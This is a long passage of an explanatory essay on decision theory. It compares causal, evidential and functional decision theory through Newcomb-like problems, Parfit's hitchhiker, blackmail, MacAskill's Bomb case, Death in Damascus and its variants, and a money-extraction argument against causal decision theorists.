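Having read the same books doesn't make *f* equal to 1, because the other player may accept FDT and misapply it. She may also doubt that the agent accepts it, which gives her a reason to defect, and an agent who knows about this doubt then has a reason to defect too. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty in a voting example by assuming common knowledge: all the voters follow the same theory, all know that they do, all know that they know, and so on. Each of ten people can spend $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. FDT agents vote because each expects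 the others to reason as she does. CDT agents stay at home unless they expect the others to vote.

The voting example is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a CDT agent would vote if she thought the chance of the other nine all voting was more than one in a thousand, and stay at home otherwise. CDT gives her no reason to expect them to vote or not to vote. In the twin dilemma, however, she defects whatever she expects her twin to do.

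Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a person and her later selves. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to her and takes a few dozen visits to the gym, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. If next week's decision will be just like this week's, an FDT agent treats them as one decision and goes to the gym. But her later self may be more tired or busier, and each such difference weakens the connection between the two decisions.

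A stranger's procedure is harder to judge. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) described an approach called superrationality, which doesn't require players to know each other. A superrational player assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that superrational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, as competent mathematicians do. In a symmetrical game, she therefore compares only the outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and she cooperates because mutual cooperation is better for her.

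Players who follow the same strategy can act differently if the strategy is random. In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading thinkers and offers $1 billion to whoever sends him a telegram by noon the next day, provided that exactly one of them does. Superrational players each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives a chance of about 38% that exactly one arrives. Players who reason by dominance all send one, since not sending one can never win, and they get nothing.

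Superrationality assumes that the game is symmetrical, that it has one correct answer, and that every player will find it. In effect, it sets *m* to 1 before the players start to deliberate. FDT assumes less, because the agent can use any value of *m* or *f* that her evidence supports, and her opponent may have different payoffs. But she has to estimate that value, and she has little evidence about a stranger. A superrational player defects if she knows that her opponent reasons in the ordinary way, and so would an FDT agent.

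Hofstadter also hoped for cooperation outside such idealised groups. Writing about the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, he asked whether the way out might lie in each person's "recognition of our own typicality". However, people can be typical without reasoning alike. If most people act on impulse, a typical person's impulse is evidence of other people's impulses, but nobody's choice depends on anybody else's reasoning.

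### When the link is only statistical

Neal argues that evidence of this kind gives no reason to cooperate. In his example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers, and each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. On the day of the payments, each learns she can cancel the payment she arranged and pay herself $1,000 instead. The payoffs are the same as the twins'. Neither cares about the other, fears revenge or expects to play again, and neither knows much about how the other makes decisions.

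Alice might still treat her own choice as evidence of Sue's. Both belong to some population of embezzlers, and Alice doesn't know how many of them would cooperate. If she finds herself cooperating, she should raise her estimate of that number and consider Sue a little more likely to cooperate, since something they share, such as their level of education, may have influenced her choice. Under EDT, Alice should cooperate if the probability that Sue cooperates is more than 0.001 higher when Alice cooperates than when she defects.

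Neal calculates how little Alice must know for this to happen. Suppose all she knows comes from watching *n* embezzlers in the same position, half of whom cooperated. Once she adds her own choice to the sample, the probability that Sue cooperates is 1/(*n* + 1) higher if Alice cooperates than if Alice defects. This difference is more than 0.001 when *n* is below about 1,000. If Alice knew the exact proportion of cooperators, she would learn nothing about Sue from her own choice.

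Neal thinks that Alice should defect anyway. Sue's choice is no more informative about Alice than about Mary or any other embezzler of the same type, so he compares the dilemma to a Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes one forecast for a whole population. If the embezzlers were paired at random, cooperators and defectors would meet cooperators equally often, so the cooperators would end up $1,000 poorer on average. They could do better only if the population were divided into groups with different rates of cooperation and people played within their own group. Even then, Neal would defect, because nobody controls which group she belongs to. He attributes any remaining discomfort to a moral intuition against the players' complete selfishness.

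A functional theorist can accept most of this. If education merely gave both women a taste for cooperating, Sue's choice doesn't depend on what Alice's procedure returns. An FDT agent in Alice's position would ignore the correlation, as she would ignore the scholarly gene in Nozick's example about choosing a career. Neal doesn't discuss what FDT recommends in the prisoner's dilemma. His argument counts against evidential reasons for cooperating and against Hofstadter's appeal to typicality.

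It is much weaker against cooperation between the twins, who know that they reason alike. Their cooperation pays because of this likeness, which random pairing removes. If each embezzler played against her own copy, every cooperator would leave with $1,000,000 and every defector with $1,000. Neal could answer, as he does about groups, that a cooperator doesn't control what kind of partner she has. The functional theorist would reply that the partner's choice comes from the procedure the agent is now carrying out, so it isn't a settled circumstance like her education. This is the same disagreement they have about Newcomb's problem.

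Functional theorists can also deny that a prediction has to be specific to one individual. Working calculators that do the same sum all give the same answer, and the connection between any two of them is no weaker because others give it too. Likewise, if Sue decides by the same reasoning as Alice, Sue's choice depends on the result of that reasoning, even if Mary's does too.

It is less clear which similarities between people are of this kind. Education may give two people the same taste, but it may also teach them the same argument, and then the common cause works through a shared procedure. Alice can't tell from the correlation alone how much of it comes from each, and FDT does not yet include a method for separating the two. With a million dollars at stake, this may not matter, because she should cooperate if there is more than one chance in a thousand that Sue shares her procedure. With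 payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability would have to be at least a third. Few strangers are that likely to share her procedure, so in many ordinary dilemmas an FDT agent should defect, as Neal recommends.

Another of Neal's examples is harder for a functional theorist to dismiss. A voter supports the liberal candidate because she is tolerant. She is also conscientious, and most conscientious people are conservative. Conscientious people tend to decide whether to vote in a similar, deliberate way. Under EDT, she should stay at home, because her voting would be a sign that many conservatives will vote too. Neal considers this bizarre and counts it against EDT, but the similarity here lies in how people decide, which is what matters to an FDT agent. An FDT agent could reply that conservatives have different goals, and that what her procedure returns for her goals doesn't determine what it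 returns for theirs. But the players in a prisoner's dilemma also have different goals, since each wants the money for herself. She would have to explain why different goals break the connection between liberals' and conservatives' choices but not the one between the twins' choices.

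## Parfit's hitchhiker

When the agent chooses, she doesn't know what the predictor forecast in Newcomb's problem, or what her twin will do in the prisoner's dilemma. In Parfit's hitchhiker, somebody has already forecast her choice and acted on the forecast, and she can see the result before she chooses.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert, where the only other driver is a stranger. Parfit cannot pay him now, so he promises a large reward if the stranger drives him home. But Parfit cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would break his promise. The stranger knows it too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

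Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will sometimes act against his own interests, and then he isn't the person the story describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with higher stakes. The agent is dying, and being left in the desert would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants her to withdraw $1,000 for him when they reach the city. He will have no way to make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy.

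### Why a CDT agent stays in the desert

Let death in the desert be worth 0 and a free ride to the city $1,000,000. A CDT agent who has reached the city intervenes on ACT. Her rescue is not downstream of that, so she compares two certain outcomes:

- Pay: $999,000
- Refuse: $1,000,000

She refuses to pay once she reaches the city. She can already predict this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay. 99 times in 100, the driver detects the lie and leaves without her.

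The hitchhiker is left in the desert partly because she knows that she won't pay. If she wrongly believed that she would, the driver would detect no lie and would take her to the city, where she would refuse. The prediction therefore starts with the hitchhiker, who works out in the desert what her decision procedure will return in the city, and the driver reads the answer from her face.

An EDT agent also refuses to pay, although she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Before the rescue, learning that she is going to pay would be good news. In the city she already knows that the driver took her, so all she would learn from paying is that she is $1,000 poorer.

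### What an FDT agent compares

FDT's calculation is easiest to follow as a comparison of policies. A policy is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT that chooses whole policies, though they say the difference doesn't matter in their cases.) Let *p* be the driver's accuracy:

- Pay on reaching the city: *p* × 999,000
- Refuse on reaching the city: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

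An agent with the first policy gets a ride when the driver is right about her, and an agent with the second gets one when he is wrong. Paying is better when

$$p > \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}999{,}000} \approx 0.50025$$

If the driver's predictions are 99% accurate, paying has an expected value of $989,010 and refusing has one of $10,000, so an FDT agent pays. The accuracy above which paying is better is even closer to one half than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer always gives up $1,000, while the hitchhiker gives it up only if she is rescued. A higher fare raises this threshold; if the driver wanted $500,000, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for paying to be better.

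The driver need not be equally good at recognising honest and dishonest passengers. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online explanation of the problem, points out that even a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces can make paying worthwhile, if the agent values the increase in her chance of survival at more than $1,000. Suppose she values survival at $1,000,000, and the driver believes 60% of the people who would pay and 50% of those who would not. Paying then has an expected value of $599,400, compared with $500,000 for refusing.

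An FDT agent pays because she intervenes on her procedure instead of her act and also doesn't condition on what she has seen. If she intervened on PROCEDURE but first took it as settled that she was in the city, she would again compare $999,000 with $1,000,000 and refuse. When an FDT agent imagines that her policy is to refuse in the city, she imagines that she is probably still in the desert, even though she is standing at a cash machine. She knows where she is, and treats the rescue as unsettled only while comparing her options.

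An odd consequence is that if the driver never makes a mistake, an FDT agent judges refusing to pay entirely by a scenario in which she never reaches the city and so never refuses. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this scenario can't be what would happen if she refused, because it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. He recommends that functional theorists talk only about what would happen if FDT returned "refuse" for this input. The correction is fair, and FDT's formula already has that form, but this doesn't settle why someone who has already reached the city should be guided by the answer.

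### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The same structure appears in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in box B before she chooses. The predictor put $1,000,000 in it if and only if he forecast that she would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees that both are full.

CDT and EDT both tell her to take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent again compares policies. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that box B was empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, her options on seeing full boxes are worth:

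- One-box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000*q* = 990,000 + 10*q*
- Two-box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000*q* = 10,010 + 990*q*

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the 10,010 as "110,00".) One-boxing is far better whatever *q* is. *q* should be 1, because leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains her nothing. One-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

With *q* equal to 1, every outcome is worth exactly $1,000 more than its counterpart in the hitchhiker's problem:

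| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | $999,000 | Sees a full box and takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and refuses | $1,000,000 | Sees a full box and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Stays in the desert | $0 | Sees an empty box and takes both | $1,000 |

Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which policy is best, so the accuracy threshold is also the same, 0.50025.

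Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing may explain this, because money is vivid in the story about the boxes, death is vivid in the story about the hitchhiker, and cheating a driver who has saved one's life seems immoral. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

This explanation also weakens the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT. If paying seems right because it is honest or grateful, a causal theorist can agree. A CDT agent who would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer will pay, and the driver will see that she means it. Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail, where a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to give in. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem removes the moral considerations, and most people's intuitions about it go against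 FDT.

### The argument from precommitment

A CDT agent in the desert would gladly sign an enforceable contract to pay, or take a pill that made her keep her word, just as she would commit to taking one box before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to predictably act as though one had. An FDT agent reaches the city without a contract or a pill, which matters because neither may be available in the desert.

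The causal theorist replies that binding oneself to pay and actually paying are different choices with different effects. Signing a contract in the desert causes the rescue, while paying in the city only costs $1,000. CDT applies the same rule both times, so it recommends signing and rejects paying. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept this inconsistency over time and consider it rational.

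Parfit used the desert case to defend a distinction of this kind when discussing the self-interest theory, according to which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Under this theory, people who cannot lie should make themselves trustworthy if they can, but keeping a costly promise is still irrational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, and called such cases "rational irrationality".

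Parfit's main example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. Whether or not the man gives in, the robber will probably kill them all to avoid being identified. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit concluded that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to enter the state that led to it.

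FDT can accept that conclusion. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) directed the example at David Gauthier, who held that acts are rational if they result from a disposition that benefits the agent. In this version, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts, which does nothing to protect his children. Gauthier's view implies that burning the manuscripts is rational. FDT does not, because the robber's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the man burns them. An FDT agent accepts a loss from an act only if someone's prediction of that act brings a benefit large enough to justify the loss.

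Another of Parfit's examples is harder for FDT. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who always carries out his threats. This man has a bomb and uses it to enslave Parfit. Neither can deceive the other. Parfit frees himself by becoming a person who always ignores threats. One day the other man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit says that he should now give up the coconut, although it was rational to become someone who wouldn't. Here the forecast is about the same act he must choose. If such lapses were rare enough and freedom valuable enough, an FDT agent would keep the coconut and die.

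Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless she sends him $1,000. He starts it only if he forecasts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly forecasts payment 0.09% of the time when the agent would refuse. An agent who would refuse then loses $900 on average, while one who would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the threat. If his error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

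Schwarz considers refusing to pay insane in a similar case, where paying a blackmailer $1 would prevent ruin and nobody will ever blackmail the agent again. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general reason for rejecting the split between binding oneself and paying. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, whereas CDT advises its followers to stop using it for future problems of this kind. Parfit argued that a theory can be true even if it advises people to believe something else. He also reported Shelly Kagan's objection to a similar argument by Gauthier, which we can adapt here. If CDT is true, FDT is false, and if CDT is false, its advice to become more like an FDT agent is no evidence for FDT.

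Kagan's objection defeats an argument that uses CDT as a premise, but Yudkowsky and Soares can appeal directly to the requirement that a theory endorse itself. That requirement is disputed, and FDT meets it only in some problems. An ordinary robber cannot tell how a sane man would respond to his threats, but he can see that a man has gone mad. An FDT agent should therefore also take Schelling's drug and stop using FDT until the robber leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares claim stability only for fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how she decides.

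The precommitment argument shows that an agent in the desert should want to be someone who will pay, which Parfit and the causal theorist already accept. Showing that paying is rational once she is in the city requires a further premise. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* offers the compromise of treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self. This consideration comes from outside decision theory and gives the same recommendations in practice. It suits the hitchhiker, who made a promise. Parfit granted that loyalty to a commitment has some appeal in the case of promises, but he saw little sense in dying out of loyalty to a policy of ignoring threats.

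### The argument from the value of information

When the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent expects free information to make her worse off. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect this, since she can always ignore the information. If the EDT agent can see into box B, she will take both boxes when it is full, and her expected payoff is $11,000. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor takes that into account, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. She would therefore pay a great deal for the blindfold. An FDT agent takes one box with or without the blindfold, so she has no reason to pay for it.

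The argument does not count against CDT in this case. A CDT agent takes both boxes and has an expected payoff of $11,000 with or without the blindfold. Similarly, she would refuse to pay the driver even if she didn't know whether she had been rescued, because paying would still have no good effects.

In the blackmail case, however, a CDT agent would want to avoid information. Before the blackmailer makes his forecast, she would pay to have her mail stopped if he would find out, because he gains nothing by threatening someone who won't read the letter. The causal theorist can answer that the usual principle about free information assumes that nobody else acts differently because the agent will have it, whereas the blackmailer does. Once he has acted, reading the letter can only help a CDT agent, since it lets her lose $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

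### The Bomb case

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which an agent will die if she ignores what she already knows. She faces two open boxes and must take one. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in the left-hand box if and only if he forecast that she would take the right-hand one. Only one in a trillion trillion of his forecasts was wrong. He left a note saying that he forecast "right" and that the bomb is therefore on the left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

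Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left box, which contains the bomb. If her procedure returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, the box would be empty, and she would save $100.

We can compare the policies as before, assuming she takes the left-hand box whenever it is empty. If she would also take it when she sees a bomb, she dies in one case in a trillion trillion, whereas refusing it then costs her $100 in practically every case. Taking it is the better policy unless her life is worth more than about 100 trillion trillion dollars to her. With a less accurate predictor, FDT gives the ordinary answer, which is to pay the $100. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, for example, an FDT agent pays when the predictor is wrong more than about once in 10,000 forecasts.

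MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. The hitchhiker is certain of both once she is in the city, so the principle requires her to refuse to pay. Anyone who thinks a purely selfish hitchhiker should pay has already rejected it. Like the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem, the principle holds the result of the forecast fixed, and whether to do that is the point in dispute.

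Bomb is still a stronger objection than the hitchhiker, because the agent has much more to lose. A hitchhiker who would pay usually reaches the city, where she pays $1,000 but has gained much more from the ride. An agent who would take the left-hand box almost never sees a bomb in it, but when she does, she gives up her life for a policy whose benefit was $100.

One defense of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, argues that critics overlook the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. On this view, taking the left-hand box is an excellent bet that has gone wrong in this one case. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left to make, while this agent can still pay $100 to walk away.

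In the comments on Schwarz's post, a reader quotes another defence, written in reply to his blackmail example. The defender argues that such a case leaves open whether the person choosing is real or only a hypothetical version of her that the predictor considered. If she makes the choice that the predictor almost certainly did not forecast, she is probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood the defender's point, but he did not see why it should affect a rational choice.

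A third answer depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. If she saw two closed boxes and no note, the forecast depended on what the procedure returns for that observation. What it returns on seeing a bomb is a separate part of the policy and affects only whether the real agent burns, so FDT tells the real agent to pay the $100. But MacAskill can restore his objection by adding that the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note.

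With that addition, a functional theorist who wants the hitchhiker to pay but the other agent to avoid the bomb needs a reason to hold the observation fixed in the bomb case but not in the hitchhiker's. The size of the loss cannot be that reason, because FDT has already multiplied it by its probability of one in a trillion trillion.

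## Death in Damascus

Unlike the earlier cases, Death in Damascus leaves a CDT agent without a firm answer, because expecting to follow CDT's advice changes the advice. Gibbard and Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978, and Solomon (2025) retells it in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. Death keeps an appointment book that lists where and when each person will die. He makes the entries weeks ahead, and they are never wrong. One day he meets the agent in the market at Damascus, looks surprised, and says that he has an appointment with her tomorrow. She knows the old tale of a man who heard this and fled to Aleppo, so she wonders which city is in the book.

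She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies, which is worth $0 to her. Otherwise she survives, which is worth $1,000,000.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Neither option dominates, so the argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem has no counterpart here.

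### Why CDT's advice reverses

Let *d* be the probability that Death will be in Damascus. Nothing the agent does now can change his book, so *d* is the same in both of a CDT agent's hypothetical scenarios:

- Stay: 1,000,000(1 − *d*)
- Flee: 1,000,000*d* − 1,000

Fleeing is better if *d* is above 0.5005. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, she needs a value for *d*, which depends on what she expects herself to do.

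Suppose she is sure that she will stay. Then she is sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999,000. She resolves to flee. But now she is sure that he will be in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −$1,000 and staying is worth $1,000,000. As soon as she is confident of either choice, CDT favours the other, which philosophers call decision instability.

When an FDT agent intervenes on PROCEDURE, Death's location changes with her act. She dies in Damascus if her procedure returns "stay", and dies in Aleppo $1,000 poorer if it returns "flee", so she stays. She would also stay if Death were fallible but equally accurate about both choices, since fleeing would cost $1,000 and leave her chance of survival unchanged. She would flee only if Death predicted people who stay more accurately than people who flee, by more than one case in a thousand. An EDT agent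 would make the same choices.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) tried to repair CDT for such cases, using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. On their view, a rational agent uses all the information freely available to her before she acts. The option that currently looks better to her is evidence of what she will do, and so of where Death will be. She should therefore become somewhat more confident that she will take that option, revise *d*, and calculate again. If she jumped straight to certainty, she would only swing back and forth between the options.

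Soares and Levinstein start with an agent who is 90% confident of staying. With the present payoffs, her deliberation might go like this:

| Probability that she stays | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $899,000 |
| 0.6 | $400,000 | $599,000 |
| 0.4 | $600,000 | $399,000 |
| 0.5005 | $499,500 | $499,500 |

She stops revising when the two values are equal, that is, when

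$$1{,}000{,}000(1-d) = 1{,}000{,}000d - 1{,}000$$

This gives *d* = 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5005. Because Death's book always matches her choice, *d* is also her probability of staying, so she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% that she will flee. The first figure is higher because fleeing is worth its price only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus.

Causal theorists disagree about what she should do next. Joyce thinks she may do either. Arntzenius holds that at this point CDT tells her only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume she flips a mental coin whose bias matches her probabilities, since an agent who often faced such cases and chose in other proportions would have inaccurate beliefs about herself. Death can foresee how the coin lands, so a CDT agent pays $1,000 to die in Aleppo just under half the time, while an FDT agent always dies in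 Damascus for free.

A causal theorist might dismiss the average difference of $499.50 as small. Wherever the CDT agent dies, she can at least say that she would have lived had she gone to the other city. Soares and Levinstein call this "cold comfort", because she knew in advance that she would die whichever city she chose.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

Much more is at stake in a variant that Arif Ahmed published in 2014 as "Dicing with Death". A merchant offers to toss a truly random coin for the agent, which will send her to Aleppo on heads and keep her in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether she accepts, but not how the coin lands. Let the toss cost $1. (Ahmed makes the journey to Aleppo free, but we can keep the fare of $1,000.)

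The coin gives the agent a real 50% chance of survival, wherever Death is. CDT and FDT agents both value buying it at 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499, but they disagree about the value of not buying it. At her equilibrium, the CDT agent values staying and fleeing at $499,500 each, so she declines to pay $1 for the coin and dies. The FDT agent values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1,000, so she buys the coin, and would do so at any price below $499,500.

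Changing the CDT agent's beliefs about Death's location would not make it choose the coin. For any *d*, the coin is worth $1 less than the average of the two cities' values, and the better city is worth at least that average. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would refuse the coin.

### Replies to the coin case

An agent who can make herself unpredictable for free has no reason to buy a coin. William Harper wrote in 1986 that an agent at equilibrium "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", and he assumed that Death could not foresee the result. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, argues against Ahmed that if Death cannot foresee how the CDT agent will break the tie, the agent survives half the time without paying the merchant's fee.

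The blog post *Dicing with death*, by Schwarz, compares CDT and EDT according to what Death can predict. With free travel, a $1 coin and survival worth $1,000,000, the average results are:

| Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | $500,000 | $499,999 |
| Only the coin | $500,000 | $0 |
| Only the tie-break | $0 | $499,999 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

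EDT does better only when Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin, which is the case Ahmed assumes. But CDT's advantage in the first two rows depends on denying other agents the same free tie-break. An EDT or FDT agent who knew that Death couldn't predict her tie-breaks would use one to choose.

Lu doubts that Ahmed's combination makes sense, because the tie-break is random from the agent's own point of view and it is unclear how Death could have foreseen it. Lu considers two explanations. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation before, and meeting him may change her habits. He might instead simulate her reasoning in full, but Lu thinks the simulation would stop at the same equilibrium she reaches, without showing which city she picks.

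This second argument is mistaken because Death may be able to foresee a choice that the agent cannot. Her tie-break may seem random to her and still follow a fixed process, such as choosing the city that comes first in the alphabet. A simulation that includes this process gives the same result. She can believe such a simulation exists without knowing its output, just as the observer of the two calculators knew that the screens would match before she knew what they would show. If her tie-break is truly random, though, Lu is right that simulation cannot predict it.

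Lu's other argument uses two penalty kicks in football. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of his shot but leaves him with a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's movements before deciding where to dive. The gadget stops those movements from revealing the shot's direction, so CDT recommends using it. The second goalkeeper decides as soon as the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu says that using the gadget against him would only give the kicker a scar. According to Lu, people who want Ahmed's coin are thinking of the first goalkeeper, but Death is like the second.

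The two goalkeeper cases show that CDT values unpredictability only before the forecast, while it can still affect the forecaster. But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties and cannot foresee the gadget's result, a kicker who uses the gadget scores half the time instead of once in a hundred. Anyone who thinks this difference matters will use the gadget against both goalkeepers. Lu concedes that CDT agents fare badly if Ahmed's assumptions hold, but replies that they are doing as well as they can in a bad situation. Lu compares Death to a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal theorists, but Death catches anyone who declines the coin, however she reached that decision.

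Solomon argues that a CDT agent may reasonably be indifferent to a free coin. At equilibrium the agent thinks that her chance of dying in Aleppo is either 1 or 0, depending on what is in the book, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. The coin replaces this with a chance of exactly one half, so it is as likely to increase her risk as to reduce it. That is correct if she ignores her own choice. But once she knows that she is going to Aleppo without the coin, she is practically certain that the chance is 1.

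Schwarz, who is sympathetic to CDT, questions whether the agent can settle at 50% in Ahmed's case. If Death can predict her tie-break, she will certainly die if she stays undecided, so every option looks better than that. But if she becomes sure that she will use the coin, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to one of them saves the fee. No choice or state of indecision is therefore stable. To make this seem less strange, he supposes that she must give up her arms to use the coin. An agent who was confident that she would do this would surely wonder whether to risk going to Aleppo instead.

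He suggests that CDT may give no verdict here, or that it may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by how well an agent in that state can expect to do, deciding to use the coin ranks highest. This is the verdict Ahmed wanted, but it follows only if the agent treats her own decision as evidence of where Death is when she compares the states.

### When the best act is dominated

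Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they offer a case meant to catch every standard version. In Death on Olympus, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where she will be. Escaping him is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501:

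| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Each city is better than Olympus in every column, so a CDT agent goes to one of them, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects to meet Death wherever she goes, so she climbs and gets $500. If Death predicts all three choices with equal accuracy, climbing has the higher expected payoff when that accuracy is above 1,001 ÷ 1,501, or about two-thirds.

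Soares and Levinstein conclude that the best act can be one that causal reasoning counts as dominated. One-boxers already say this about Newcomb's problem, and a causal theorist can answer as before that, wherever Death is, the climber would have done better in either city. The Olympus case also shows a limit on how far anyone can repair CDT. More careful deliberation may change which undominated act the agent chooses, but it cannot lead her to climb the mountain while she keeps the dominance principle.

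### Making money from a CDT agent

Nobody profits from the agent's trouble in Death in Damascus, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who could profit from a similar problem. She offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and he has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

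The box he buys contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. EDT and FDT buyers decline. A CDT buyer reasons from the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ that the seller predicted he would take box 1, box 2 or neither. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of the boxes has a probability of one half or more of being full. He buys that box because doing so seems to gain him at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

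In the online discussion *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a reader objected that a buyer who expects to lose money should decline. The reply was that calculating the expected loss means treating his choice of box as evidence about its contents, which CDT does not let him do when he values the options. He also cannot settle on declining, because if he is sure he will decline, both boxes are probably full and buying one looks even better.

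Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one with a Dutch book, a series of deals that leaves someone worse off whatever happens. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer still treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict, so he expects to buy a box and lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

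An online article, *Death in Damascus*, gives a similar trade for Gibbard and Harper's case. While the agent is choosing a city, someone offers her a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. If she thinks her chances are even, the ticket is worth $5.50 to her and she buys it. Once she has chosen, she expects to die and sells the ticket back for a cent. Deliberating to equilibrium first would not protect her, because her chances still look about even at equilibrium.

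### Can a causal theorist keep the money?

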